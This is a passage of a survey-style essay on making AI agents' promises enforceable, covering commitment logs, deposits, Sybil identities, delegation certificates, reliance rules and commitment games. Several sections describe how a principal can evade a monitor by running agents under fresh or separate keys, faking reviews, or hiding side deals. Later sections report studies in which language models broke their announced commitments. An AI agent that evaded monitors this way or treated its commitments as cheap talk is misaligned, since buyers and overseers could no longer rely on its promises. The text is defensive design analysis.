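The penalty for a repeated number should be small because two copies of an agent can make that mistake without harming anyone. Promising 120 machines may do more harm, but the agent can hire the 20 it lacks. If it lost its deposit under the log's rules as soon as promise 18 appeared, it might be unable to afford them. Language models still misread contracts, so a program should not take a deposit based on a model's interpretation of "priority access".

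*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents Recourse, a system for handling claims when an agent with permission to change a company's data causes damage, such as deleting too many database rows. The system separates routine claims from disputed ones. Before the agent acts, a contract sets what it may touch, how to repair any damage, what counts as evidence and how much the victim can claim. The deposit must cover all open claims plus the largest possible payout for the new action.

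The system first tries to repair any damage, so the payout only covers what is left. The claimant then posts a bond and submits signed receipts. If the receipts are enough to calculate the payout, the claim is paid unless someone posts their own bond to challenge it within a set period. A claim with weak evidence, such as a receipt that only the agent's operator signed, goes to an arbitrator. The agent can keep working in the meantime if its deposit is still large enough.

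Recourse doesn't cover conflicting promises, but its procedure would suit the rental contracts. The agent would have until the day before the rental to find 20 more machines. If it failed, the data centre's signed delivery record would show the shortage, and C could claim $50 for each missing machine. During the challenge period, the agent could point to a release that C had overlooked.

A deposit penalty depends on someone being willing to check claims. Suppose the claimant and the challenger each post $100, the winner takes the loser's bond, and checking a claim costs $10. A challenge is worthwhile only if the challenger thinks the claim is more than 55% likely to be false. Small claims may go unchecked because the possible reward is so low.

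Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse mostly on simulated failures. It cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that checked permissions and repaired damage but paid nothing. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rules did equally well, but with a blockchain, buyers don't have to trust whoever runs the escrow service. When claims were inflated and nobody challenged them, losses were about five times as high. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims. A deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous claims but not sixteen, so a single power cut that affects many buyers could exhaust it.

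### Who gets the money

Ethereum destroys the money it takes from offenders, apart from a reward for reporting them. The reward goes to the validator that puts the evidence in a block, even if someone else found it. Eth2book explains that paying the finder separately would achieve little, because the validator could copy the report and submit it as its own. A commitment log could prevent such copying by letting the finder log a sealed version of the report first and reveal its contents later.

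The reward should be well below the penalty. Ethereum's current specification, *Electra*, sets both the initial penalty and the reward for including the evidence at 1/4096 of the offender's effective balance. If the offender's owner also runs the validator that includes the evidence, the owner recovers the initial penalty, but not the later losses.

In the rental case, B and C should have first claim on the deposit because they bear the loss. But the agent could sign a sham contract with an accomplice, who then claims the deposit before B does. To prevent this, the log could reserve part of the deposit for B when it records the agent's promise to B. The accomplice could then claim only what was left.

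False accusations are mostly a problem when someone has to interpret the evidence. Nobody can forge two promises numbered 17 without the agent's key, but C could easily exaggerate what "priority access" meant. Bindschaedler and colleagues guard against false accusations by using an existing arbitration service that makes the losing side pay the fees, but they did not test this protection.

### What it costs to lock up a deposit

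An honest agent gets its deposit back but can't use the money in the meantime. At 10% a year, locking up $42,500 for one week costs about $80. If the agent signs in early March for a week in June, the money is tied up for around 14 weeks and the cost rises to over $1,100, which may be more than the agent earns from the rental.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, calculates a deposit of $376,259 for one high-risk task. Customers would have to pay agents enough to cover the cost of locking up that much money, and *AgentCity* acknowledges that only operators with cheap capital could afford to take part. In a model by Gatta and colleagues, larger deposits discourage cheating but also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort the agent puts in.

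Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that making an undisputed claim on Ethereum's main network also costs about $167 in fees, at the prices they assume. That is about a sixth of the $1,000 C could claim for 20 missing machines.

*AgentCity* suggests that small operators could pool money for deposits. However, an agent that risks mostly other people's money has less reason to be careful. Helius raises the same concern about Solana, where most of a validator's stake comes from customers, who would bear the loss if the stake were slashed. One remedy it discusses is making validators put up some of their own money, and a pool could require the same of its agents.

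## New identities and sub-agents as ways around the log

A lost deposit or a bad record deters the rental company only if buyers can recognise its agents. Suppose a monitor proves in March that the company's agent promised 120 machines when the company could supply only 100. Buyers stop dealing with that agent's key. The company then generates a new key, which takes a fraction of a second, and its agent returns in April with no history. Economists call this whitewashing.

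The company can also avoid getting caught in the first place by running two agents with separate keys. One promises 60 machines to B, and the other promises 60 to C. A monitor that adds up the promises under each key finds two totals of 60, both below 100, and reports nothing.

### What free names cost newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled what happens to trust when anyone can change names for free. In each round, players pair up at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up what a name has done before, but not who is behind it.

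If players can't change their names, they can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate for one round with anyone who cheated in the previous round. If they can change names freely, this rule fails, because a cheat can take a new name and others will cooperate with it as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, but then one accidental violation would end cooperation for everyone.

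It works better if veterans cooperate with each other but sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept it. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round. Veterans then have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, so a newcomer earns about −0.05 on average in its first round, while a veteran earns about 1.06. A veteran that cheats gains 1 immediately, but it has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, when it returns as a newcomer and earns 1.11 less. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1, which cancels the gain.

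If α is the share of players who leave each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is 0.947 when 10% leave and 0.889 when 20% do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers have to pay dues because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. In the rental market, a new agent might have to accept small orders, or wait for its money until the week is over.

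An entry fee has the same effect without anyone having to cheat newcomers, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee would have to exceed about 111 to deter a rich player from cheating and paying again. A poor player would never join, because it can expect to earn only about 10 over its time in the game. A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest players, but someone has to decide who cheated.

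A fixed fee also protects small deals better than large ones. Gatta and colleagues' model of an agent's reputation includes the cost of rebuilding a business under a new name. Suppose an agent earns 5% of the money it handles, could steal 30%, and would need $10,000 to re-establish itself. If we ignore future business and the cost of good service, cheating pays better once the agent handles more than $40,000, because the extra 25% is then worth more than $10,000.

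### Why counting keys doesn't count owners

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which considers a network where computers know each other only through messages and no trusted authority vouches for anyone. In such a network, the only direct way to show that two keys have different owners is to require simultaneous work from both that one owner could not do alone.

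Suppose the marketplace makes every new key solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute. The rental company has 100 machines, so it can register 100 keys in that minute. If the marketplace tests keys at different times, a single machine can register any number of them. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help much either. If a new key needs only three existing keys to vouch for it, an owner with three keys can add as many more as it likes.

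Douceur concluded that fake identities can be kept out without an authority only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all the identities at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. None of these conditions is realistic in a large network. The proof doesn't rule out a trusted authority that checks identities, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that in practice such checks have to be manual or in person, which is expensive.

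The problem is already visible in registries for AI agents. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such registries, has been running on Ethereum since January 2026, and anyone can register. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service. Owners are not allowed to review their own agents, but they can get around this by using a new wallet. The researchers traced the first funds sent to reviewers' wallets and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as belonging to coordinated groups. On Base, the cheapest of the three, one fake review costing about a quarter of a cent was enough to lift the median agent's average rating above 90 out of 100.

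Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal rather than each address. But wallets don't reliably identify principals. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities to one account, then transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. A monitor that grouped agents by the account that registered them would treat thousands of users as one promisor. A careful cheat, meanwhile, could fund each wallet from a different source to hide the link between them.

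*AgentValve* (2026) limits buyers' losses instead of counting owners. It caps payments according to how much honest agents are willing to risk on a group, and adding fake members doesn't raise that amount. If honest buyers will risk $10,000 in total on the rental company's agents, those agents can still get only $10,000 after adding a thousand new keys. However, the cap doesn't reveal that two of the keys have promised the same machines.

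### Linking agents to their principal

To find a conflict between two agents of one company, a monitor has to apply the capacity rule to the company's total. Each remedy helps with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Agent returns under a new key | Two agents promise 60 machines each | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry fee or deposit** | Each new key costs money | Little effect, since the company can pay twice | Keeps out honest newcomers with little money |
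| **Identity tied to a legal person** | The old record follows the company | A monitor can add up the promises | Identity checks and less privacy |
| **Delegation certificates** | No effect unless someone also checks the principal | Buyers can see that the agents share a principal | The company has to issue, track and revoke them |
| **Register of machines** | The new key can't book a machine that is already taken | The data centre rejects at least 20 of the bookings | Needs a trusted registrar and doesn't cover exclusive dealing |

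*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity, using a zero-knowledge proof to avoid publishing the identity documents. A company may still deny that an agent is its own, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a separate threat from fake identities. A delegation certificate makes this denial harder. The company signs a statement such as "this key may promise up to 60 machines until 31 March", and the agent attaches it to every promise. If the agent uses a helper, the agent can sign a further certificate for it with the same or tighter limits.

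These chains add little overhead. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents, each link adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a simple certificate takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. But tightening the limits at every step doesn't prevent conflicts. A company with 100 machines can permit two agents to promise 60 each, because each permission on its own is within the company's limit.

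Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a remedy for a similar problem with payments, where two requests can both pass a spending limit because they read the same balance. Their system, which their company ChainIT is marketing, reserves the money in one indivisible step before authorising a payment. If the rental company did this with machines, the first agent would reserve 60 and the second could get no more than 40. Splitting the machines in advance would remove the need for a shared counter, but with 50 each, neither agent could fill an order for 60.

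Only parts of this are in use. ERC-8004 gives agents names without establishing who owns them. Maintainer's Agent Record can show that the same key is still in use, but it doesn't require a link to a legal person. In Hood's proposal each platform keeps its own log, so a company with agents on two platforms would appear in two logs. Payment cards are further ahead. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase for a cardholder.

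On the open internet, the technical standards for credentials are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted organisation that issues credentials to agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the issuer can't reach everyone who might rely on it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

### Shell companies, brokers and sold keys

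An identity check reveals a company, but not necessarily the person who controls it. The rental company's owner could set up a second company and give it the second agent. The marketplace can require every company to sign a list of other companies under the same control, so that an omission is at least evidence of deceit. The list is less important for machines because the data centre keeps a register. It is more important for exclusive dealing, where the log's entries must also cover related companies.

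Agents may also hire agents from other companies. Suppose a broker's agent finds a customer, C. If the broker signs on the rental company's behalf, the company owes C 60 machines. If the broker rents 60 machines from the company and rents them on to C, the log has to link the company's promise to the broker with the broker's promise to C, as it does when a buyer assigns its claim.

Both sides need to sign the record of who hired whom. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares records that only the hired side signs with records that both sides sign. If only the broker signs, a thief who steals its key can claim that the rental company hired the broker. A broker may also work for several companies. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent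 chain of authorisation remains valid. The rental company could therefore dismiss the broker without cutting it off from its other clients.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests model fingerprints, along with deposits and statements from operators, as possible ways to tell agents apart. A fingerprint is a poor way to decide which promises to add up. Unrelated companies often run copies of the same model, and their agents may write alike and make the same mistakes. But each company has its own machines, so adding up their promises would produce false conflicts. The rental company could also use two different models, with different fingerprints, to sell the same 100 machines.

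A company with a good record can sell its key. ERC-8004 makes agent identities transferable tokens, so a buyer gets the reviews along with the name. Even without a sale, the owner can replace the software behind the name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that older reputation systems don't address this. A commitment log could require the buyer and seller to sign an entry recording the sale. It could then reset the reputation and keep the seller responsible for existing promises until the promisees release the seller. But the seller can hand over a copy of the secret key without telling anyone. Tying the key to a legal person discourages this, because the seller risks being held to whatever the buyer signs.

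### When the principal is bound by both promises

Suppose the rental company did set up both agents, and neither knew about the other. The company might argue that it never agreed to rent out 120 machines, but it would have little support under the law of agency. An agent has actual authority to do what its principal told it to do. It also has apparent authority to do what the other side reasonably believes the principal allowed, if that belief comes from something the principal said or did. A limit that the principal kept to itself usually doesn't count against the other side.

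These rules developed for human representatives, and courts may treat software as the company's tool instead of its legal agent. That would hardly help the company, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

The company gave each agent a certificate for 60 machines, and B and C each relied on one of the certificates. Both contracts should therefore bind the company, especially because only it could have coordinated the two agents.

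The answer could change if C had read the log. C would then have known that the company had 100 machines and had promised 60 to B, so it could hardly have believed that the second agent was allowed to promise another 60. The marketplace should specify in its rules whether the same applies to a buyer that had not read the log.

If a stranger's agent merely claims to represent the company, the company isn't bound, because the claim doesn't come from the company. The company may still become bound if it later approves the deal, for instance by knowingly keeping C's payment.

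Changes of authority are harder to handle. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. A seller that had seen the $20,000 limit and had not been told of the change would have a good argument that the deal is binding. The argument would be much weaker if the certificate included an instruction for sellers to check the current limit before signing.

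### One identity per principal, without a name

Tying every key to a legal person lets anyone who reads the log follow a company's deals for years and across markets. This exposure can be worse for individuals. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function without some anonymity.

Buyers can hold an agent to its record without knowing its owner's name. Ford and Strauss argued in 2008 that accountability online usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They proposed holding in-person social events where each attendee would receive one pseudonym.

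Friedman and Resnick get a similar result with a blind signature, which they compare to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The rental company writes a new public key on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with its real name. An authority checks that the company has never had a key for this market, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the authority's signature onto the letter. The company takes out the letter and has a certified key that the authority has never seen. It should wait a random time before using the key, or the authority could guess whose it is.

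If the company has a separate key for each market, nobody can use the keys to link its machine rentals to its borrowing. Within the rental market, a monitor can still add up everything the company has promised, and the company can't return under a second certified key after a conflict. Punishments can also be short, since one round was enough in the model with permanent names.

*Toward Web 4.0* argues that methods for proving that each account belongs to a different human don't carry over to agents, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. This problem matters less if the credential belongs to the principal. The company can run as many agents as it likes, provided each has a certificate under the company's one key for that market.

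A cheat can also borrow someone else's credential or, where companies are cheap to set up, get more credentials by setting up more companies. Separate keys hide conflicts between markets, such as a company pledging the same deposit in two of them. And if the company breaks its promise to C, C may not know whom to sue. The authority couldn't identify the company even under a court order, because it never saw which key it signed. So C should promise or pay an anonymous company no more than the company's deposit would cover.

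## Deals kept off the log, and rules that make logging worthwhile

A company with only one key can still make promises that never reach the log. Suppose the log shows that the rental company has promised 60 of its 100 machines to B. No proof from the log can rule out other signed promises, so the company owes at least 60 machines and may owe 120.

A promise is more likely to stay hidden if the other party also wants to hide it. If the company promises C 60 machines, C gains by logging the deal, because later buyers can then see that those machines are promised, and the entry secures C's place in the queue.

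C's interests change if the company has promised to rent only to B, which pays extra for this. The company could keep the extra money and secretly rent machines to C at a discount, which would suit both the company and C as long as B didn't find out. B would want C's deal logged, but it has no copy of C's contract and may not know that C exists.

### Leitner's model of voluntary reports

*Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades* (Leitner, 2012) studies a market in which businesses can promise the same money to several partners and then default. Each business has $1 to invest in a project. Halfway through, the project either produces some cash or needs the same amount to survive. There are two types of business, and when one type has spare cash, the other needs it. Two businesses of different types can therefore insure each other by agreeing that whichever has the cash will pay it to the other.

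A business needs only one such contract. A business that breaks a contract loses its project. But outsiders can't see how many contracts a business has signed or whether it invested its dollar.

Suppose a completed project pays $1.60 and the payment between partners is 50 cents. An honest business ends up with $1.60. A cheat spends its dollar on itself and signs as many contracts as it can. Half the time, its partners have the cash and each pays it 50 cents, and the other half, it owes each of them 50 cents and pays nobody. With n contracts, it can expect 1 + 0.25n dollars, which is $1.50 for two contracts and $1.75 for three. Cheating is therefore more profitable than honesty only with three or more contracts.

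Leitner adds a central body to which each business can report its partner's name, at a small cost. The body counts the reports about each business and announces the names of those that have reached a limit, and others then refuse to deal with them. The right limit here is two:

| Limit | Cheat's payoff if partners report every contract | Cheat's payoff with one extra, unreported contract | What happens |
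|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.25 | $1.50 | Cheating never pays, so partners save the cost of reporting |
| 2 | $1.50 | $1.75 | Cheating pays only if a partner fails to report, so partners report |
| 3 | $1.75 | $2.00 | Cheating always pays, so nobody signs |

In the middle row, suppose C signs with a business and doesn't report it. The business's count stays at zero, so it can sign two more contracts and will then default on all three, including C's. C reports the deal to protect itself, and its partner reports C for the same reason. If a project pays R per dollar and the payment is X, the limit is 2(R − 1)/X, rounded down to a whole number but never below one. In the example, 1.2/0.5 = 2.4, so the limit is two.

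The central body must not publish the exact counts. An honest business needs only one contract, so if everyone could see that a business seeking a contract already had one, they would conclude that it planned to cheat, and they would turn it away. The limit would in effect fall to one, and partners would stop reporting. Leitner concludes that a public bulletin board cannot replace the central body.

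With the right limit, businesses do as well as they would if secret contracts were impossible. Without reports, they have to put up cash as collateral, which limits how many contracts a cheat can afford. In the example, the collateral under Leitner's formula is about 14 cents of each dollar, and the honest payoff falls to about $1.52. In the model, reporting is also worth more when deals cost little to make, because a cheat can then sign more of them. AI agents that negotiate in seconds would make that cost very low.

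### Does the model fit AI agents?

Leitner claims that the scheme works even if businesses collude. Two partners can't profit at the expense of outsiders, because a business that defaults does so on all its contracts, including the one with its accomplice. But the rental company could deliver all of C's machines, leave B short, and share the gain with C. If the same principal owns both the company and C, C doesn't need protection from the company.

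Exclusive dealing doesn't fit the model either. In the model, a partner that keeps a deal secret risks becoming a victim, but in the secret rental C gets its machines and only B loses.

Other assumptions are easier to meet. The central body has to recognise a business under any name, which it could do if each company had one certified key. It also has to know how much a cheat could gain. After a business signs its first contract, the body must keep to its own rule and let the business sign a second, even though only a cheat would want one. A regulator might be tempted to step in, but a published program would apply the rule anyway. The model also assumes that a cheat can always find another partner, which seems realistic for agents in a large online market.

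The warning against publishing counts matters less for machine rentals. A company with 100 machines normally has several buyers, so a second contract isn't a sign that it plans to cheat. If the counts would reveal too much, the company could hide them with sealed values.

### When buyers can see a seller's total

Acharya and Bisin (2014), in *Counterparty risk externality*, compare private trading between pairs of firms with a clearing system that registers every trade and shows the market each firm's total. Their main example is the insurer AIG, which had sold many investors protection against losses on mortgage-backed products. In September 2008 investors learned that AIG didn't have enough cash to back this protection, which made it worth much less.

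In their numerical example, an insurer can pay out $10 in a bad year. Each contract promises $1 in that year, so the insurer can honour ten. Buyers can't see how many it has sold, so the price doesn't depend on the total, and the insurer is tempted to collect more premiums and default later. What holds it back is the cost of default, which rises with the number of contracts:

| Cost of default per contract | Contracts sold | What each pays in a bad year |
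|---|---|---|
| Above about $0.55 | 10 | $1.00 |
| $0.50 | About 11 | $0.91 |
| $0.01 | About 548 | $0.02 |

The buyers expect the default, pay less for each contract and buy more of them, so together they still receive $10. In this example the insurer bears the whole loss, which is about $5.50 in default costs in each of the last two rows. It would be better off if it could prove to buyers that it had sold only ten contracts.

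If buyers can see how many contracts the insurer has sold, they pay less per contract as the total rises above ten. The insurer then earns nothing extra from an eleventh contract and has no reason to sell it. Acharya and Bisin argue that a registry open only to regulators would not have this effect, because buyers need the information when they agree on a price. For the same reason, publishing trades at the end of the day may be too late. If firms both buy and sell the same kind of contract, as brokers do, buyers also need to know about the firms that owe money to their seller.

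This differs from Leitner's advice to hide the counts because Acharya and Bisin assume that the clearing system already has a record of every trade, while Leitner asks how to get businesses to report trades they could hide. A commitment log can safely publish totals if the parties have some other reason to log their deals.

### How browsers made certificate logging compulsory

Certificate Transparency gives such a reason through a reliance rule, under which browsers accept a website's certificate only if it comes with receipts from recognised logs. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the receipts must come from different operators. Apple also requires at least two, according to the policy text quoted in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*.

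Under this policy, Chrome refuses to accept unlogged certificates, so nobody has to investigate or impose a fine. Google doesn't treat issuing one as misconduct. A website with an unlogged certificate loses visitors immediately, and its owner will look for an issuer that logs certificates. Most site owners never have to think about this, because the issuer submits the certificate for them.

According to DigiCert (2026), a large certificate issuer, Google first applied the rule in 2015 to "extended validation" certificates, for which the issuer checks the organisation behind the website. According to the US government notice *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, Chrome then extended the rule to all public certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* (2021) says that Chrome's large market share made logging effectively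 compulsory for every website. Apple followed in October 2018.

Firefox took much longer. It began enforcing the rule on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and on Android later that year (Mozilla, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*).

Until recently, issuers could leave a public certificate out of the logs if the customer accepted browser warnings. DigiCert says some customers asked for this because their domain names revealed future brands or details of their networks. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) ended this option on 15 June 2026. Issuers that want Chrome to trust them must now log a precertificate before they issue the certificate. The rule doesn't cover private certificates, which browsers don't trust by default, so customers who need secrecy can use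 those.

The rule has also blocked honest websites. SSLMate, a certificate company, reports that in March 2023 issuers produced more than 150,000 certificates with invalid receipts, which Safari and Chrome rejected. In May 2022 Chrome caused errors on some websites by retiring several logs too early.

Keeler explains that Firefox verifies only the signatures on the receipts and does none of the "complicated Merkle tree stuff". If two log operators signed receipts for a certificate and then left it out of their logs, Firefox would still accept the certificate.

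### A reliance rule for promises

Leitner mentions a simple reliance rule, a clause that makes a contract void unless the central body confirms that both sides reported it. Such a clause helps if one side might forget or cheat, but not if both want to keep the deal secret, because they can leave the clause out.

A certificate is useless if visitors' browsers reject it, whereas C can use the machines as soon as the company gives it access. A reliance rule for promises therefore needs support from others whose help the deal requires:

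| Who applies the rule | What they do | How a determined pair could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Pay nothing until the promise is in the log | C agrees to pay anyway |
| Data centre | Gives access only for logged bookings | The company books machines for itself and runs C's programs on them |
| Payment provider | Releases money only with an inclusion proof | They use another provider or disguise the payment |
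| Insurer or deposit holder | Compensates only for logged promises | They trust each other enough to go without cover |
| Court | Ranks unlogged promises behind logged ones | They never go to court |

The data centre is the closest equivalent to a browser because it controls access to the machines. Buyers can apply the rule without waiting for anyone else, and that alone would prevent most double promises to buyers who want their deals logged.

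Acharya and Bisin show that having courts rank hidden claims last can still fail to protect logged ones. Suppose the company owes its logged buyers exactly as much as it can pay, then signs a hidden contract with D. When it can't pay D, D forces it into bankruptcy. D ranks last and gets nothing, but legal costs use up some of the money meant for the logged buyers. The rule works better if holders of hidden claims can pursue only what is left after the logged claims, and can't start proceedings that reduce the money available for those claims.

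### Side deals that both parties want to hide

The secret rental to C is the hardest case for a reliance rule. Suppose the rental would earn the company $4,000 and save C $1,000, so together they gain $5,000 by hiding it from B. Without an enforceable contract, each faces a 10% risk of losing $3,000 because the other backs out. The expected loss is $300 each, or $600 in total, so they still expect to come out $4,400 ahead.

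They can reduce the risk further if C pays each morning for that day's machines. Neither then relies on a promise for more than a few hours, so it hardly matters that no court would enforce one. A reliance rule therefore discourages hidden promises about next month much more effectively than it discourages deals completed on the spot.

Records that the pair doesn't control are more promising. B could insist on a clause that lets an auditor compare the log with the company's payments and the data centre's list of who used the machines. If C's programs ran on machines that the company had booked for itself, the payments might still reveal the rental.

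B could also try to make the company and C distrust each other. Its exclusive contract could reserve part of the company's deposit for whoever first reveals a hidden deal, including the other party to it. C could then use its signed contract as evidence to claim the reward, and the company would have to worry that C would do so, much as partners in Leitner's model worry about each other. But C could also propose a secret deal just to collect the reward. This would be unprofitable if the reward were less than C paid the company and C also had to give up the machines.

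The log does at least stop C from plausibly claiming that it didn't know about B's exclusive contract, if that contract was logged before C signed. In many countries, B could then sue C as well as the company, because knowingly persuading someone to break a contract is itself a legal wrong.

### Small sellers, emergencies and casual assurances

A strict rule can hurt honest sellers. A small business with ten machines may lack the software, identity papers or money to log its deals, and buyers would then have to treat its promises as worthless. The marketplace could log deals for small sellers, as certificate issuers do for websites, and charge a fee based on the size of the deal.

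Emergencies need an exception too. If a hospital's computers fail at night while the log is offline, the hospital can't delay renting replacements. The rule could make the contract valid at once and allow a day to log it. An agent could abuse this by calling every secret deal an emergency, so the contract's priority should still date from when it is logged. B would keep its machines if it had logged its own promise first.

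Google has made a similar choice for Chrome. A copy that has had no security updates and no new list of logs for 70 days stops enforcing the rule. A marketplace that stopped enforcing its rule during an outage would keep trading, but an attacker could then switch off the rule by keeping the log offline long enough.

The most serious danger comes from assurances never meant as contracts. An agent might tell a nervous customer, "Don't worry, we'll always find you 20 machines." If courts ignored every unlogged promise, the agent could say such things freely because no one could enforce them. England had a similar problem with its Statute of Frauds of 1677, which made some contracts unenforceable without a signed document. The statute protected people from invented promises but also let others escape real ones, so courts developed exceptions, such as one for buyers of land who had already acted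 on a spoken promise.

It seems fairer to limit the rule to disputes between buyers. An unlogged promise would still bind the company that made it, so the company would gain nothing by keeping the promise informal. The customer could claim compensation, but couldn't take machines away from a buyer whose promise was in the log.

### Who sets the rule

Whoever decides which logs count can make a promise worthless without changing it. In Certificate Transparency, Google holds most of that power. Until April 2022, Chrome required at least one receipt from a log run by Google, a requirement that Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* describes as a single point of failure. Firefox still takes its list of trusted logs from Google, according to Keeler. Google also reserves the right to restrict issuers that break its rules, or to remove them from Chrome's trusted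 list.

Google's competitors limit this power somewhat. Hardenize notes that Apple adopted different requirements in April 2021. But a website that wants to reach everyone has to satisfy both companies, so competition can add rules instead of relaxing them.

The operator of a rental marketplace would be more tempted to abuse its position, particularly if it also rented out machines. It could delay a rival's log entries, charge more for them or find fault with their format. The marketplace's rules should therefore require the log to accept any correctly signed promise within a fixed time, and let an outside body hear complaints.

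Accepting entries in several independent logs would also help, although monitors would have to read all of them. Leitner shows that four central bodies with a limit of one contract each can replace a single body with a limit of four. Under this scheme, the logs wouldn't need to share their records. For machines, each of four logs could accept promises of up to 25, but a buyer who wanted 60 would have to sign contracts in three of them.

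## Credible commitment and the race to commit first

Once others rely on a log, an agent can also use it to put pressure on them. Suppose a data centre offers 100 machines as a single lot, and B and C want to rent it together. If they can't agree on how to divide it by midnight, the lot goes to someone else. Each can insist on 60 machines or be flexible. The table shows how many machines B gets, then C:

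| | C is flexible | C insists |
|---|---|---|
| **B is flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **B insists** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither buyer knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each insists 20% of the time. Both then insist in 4% of cases and lose the lot. Across all cases, each gets 48 machines on average.

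B can do better by giving up its freedom to compromise, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960. If C knows that B can't accept fewer than 60 machines, C has to choose between 40 and none, so it takes 40. In the drivers' version, B throws its steering wheel out of the window while C is watching.

B cannot bind itself by promising C "I will never accept fewer than 60", because C would happily release B from that promise. B has to make the promise to someone else, such as an investor D, and agree to pay D a penalty for giving way. If each machine is worth $100 to B, the penalty must exceed $4,000, the value of 40 machines. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a study of threats between states, calls this "burning bridges", because it makes backing down more costly. Even so, C may suspect that B will pay D a smaller sum at the last minute to cancel the penalty.

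### What a log adds to a commitment

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) credits Schelling with the view that a commitment works only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. The rival must also learn of it before acting, because learning of it later can't change that action.

A log helps C see B's commitment in time. C can read what B signed, and a witnessed tree head shows that the entry was there before C chose. But the log doesn't make B keep the commitment. That requires a penalty and someone able to collect it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) similarly lists devices that enforce commitments separately from tools that identify agents. The log does let C check that D holds a deposit and that nobody has logged its release.

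Making a commitment public does little by itself to make language models keep it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned nine models public announcements of what they would do in six games, with no penalty for breaking them. The models broke these announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They might behave differently with promises they wrote themselves.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models formed private plans, made announcements and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and bind nobody. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. C therefore can't assume that "I commit" means the same to B as it does to C.

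### When the first move is hard to see

Even a binding commitment may lose its value if the other side can't observe it perfectly, as Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed. Huck and Müller tested this with a game modelled on two companies in one market. The leader decides how much to produce, and the follower then gets a report of that decision and responds. The table shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's:

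| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the report is always right, the leader produces a lot, the follower responds by producing little, and the leader earns 4.80.

Now suppose the report is wrong 1% of the time. A follower that is certain the leader will produce a lot will dismiss a report of moderate output as a mistake and produce little. But the leader can then switch to moderate output and earn 6.40, so the follower was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither side chooses at random, both produce moderate output and the leader earns 3.20, the same as if the follower had seen no report.

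Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. With 1% errors, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. A report of moderate output is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower can't dismiss it and responds by producing little about 49% of the time. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, nearly as much as with perfect reports.

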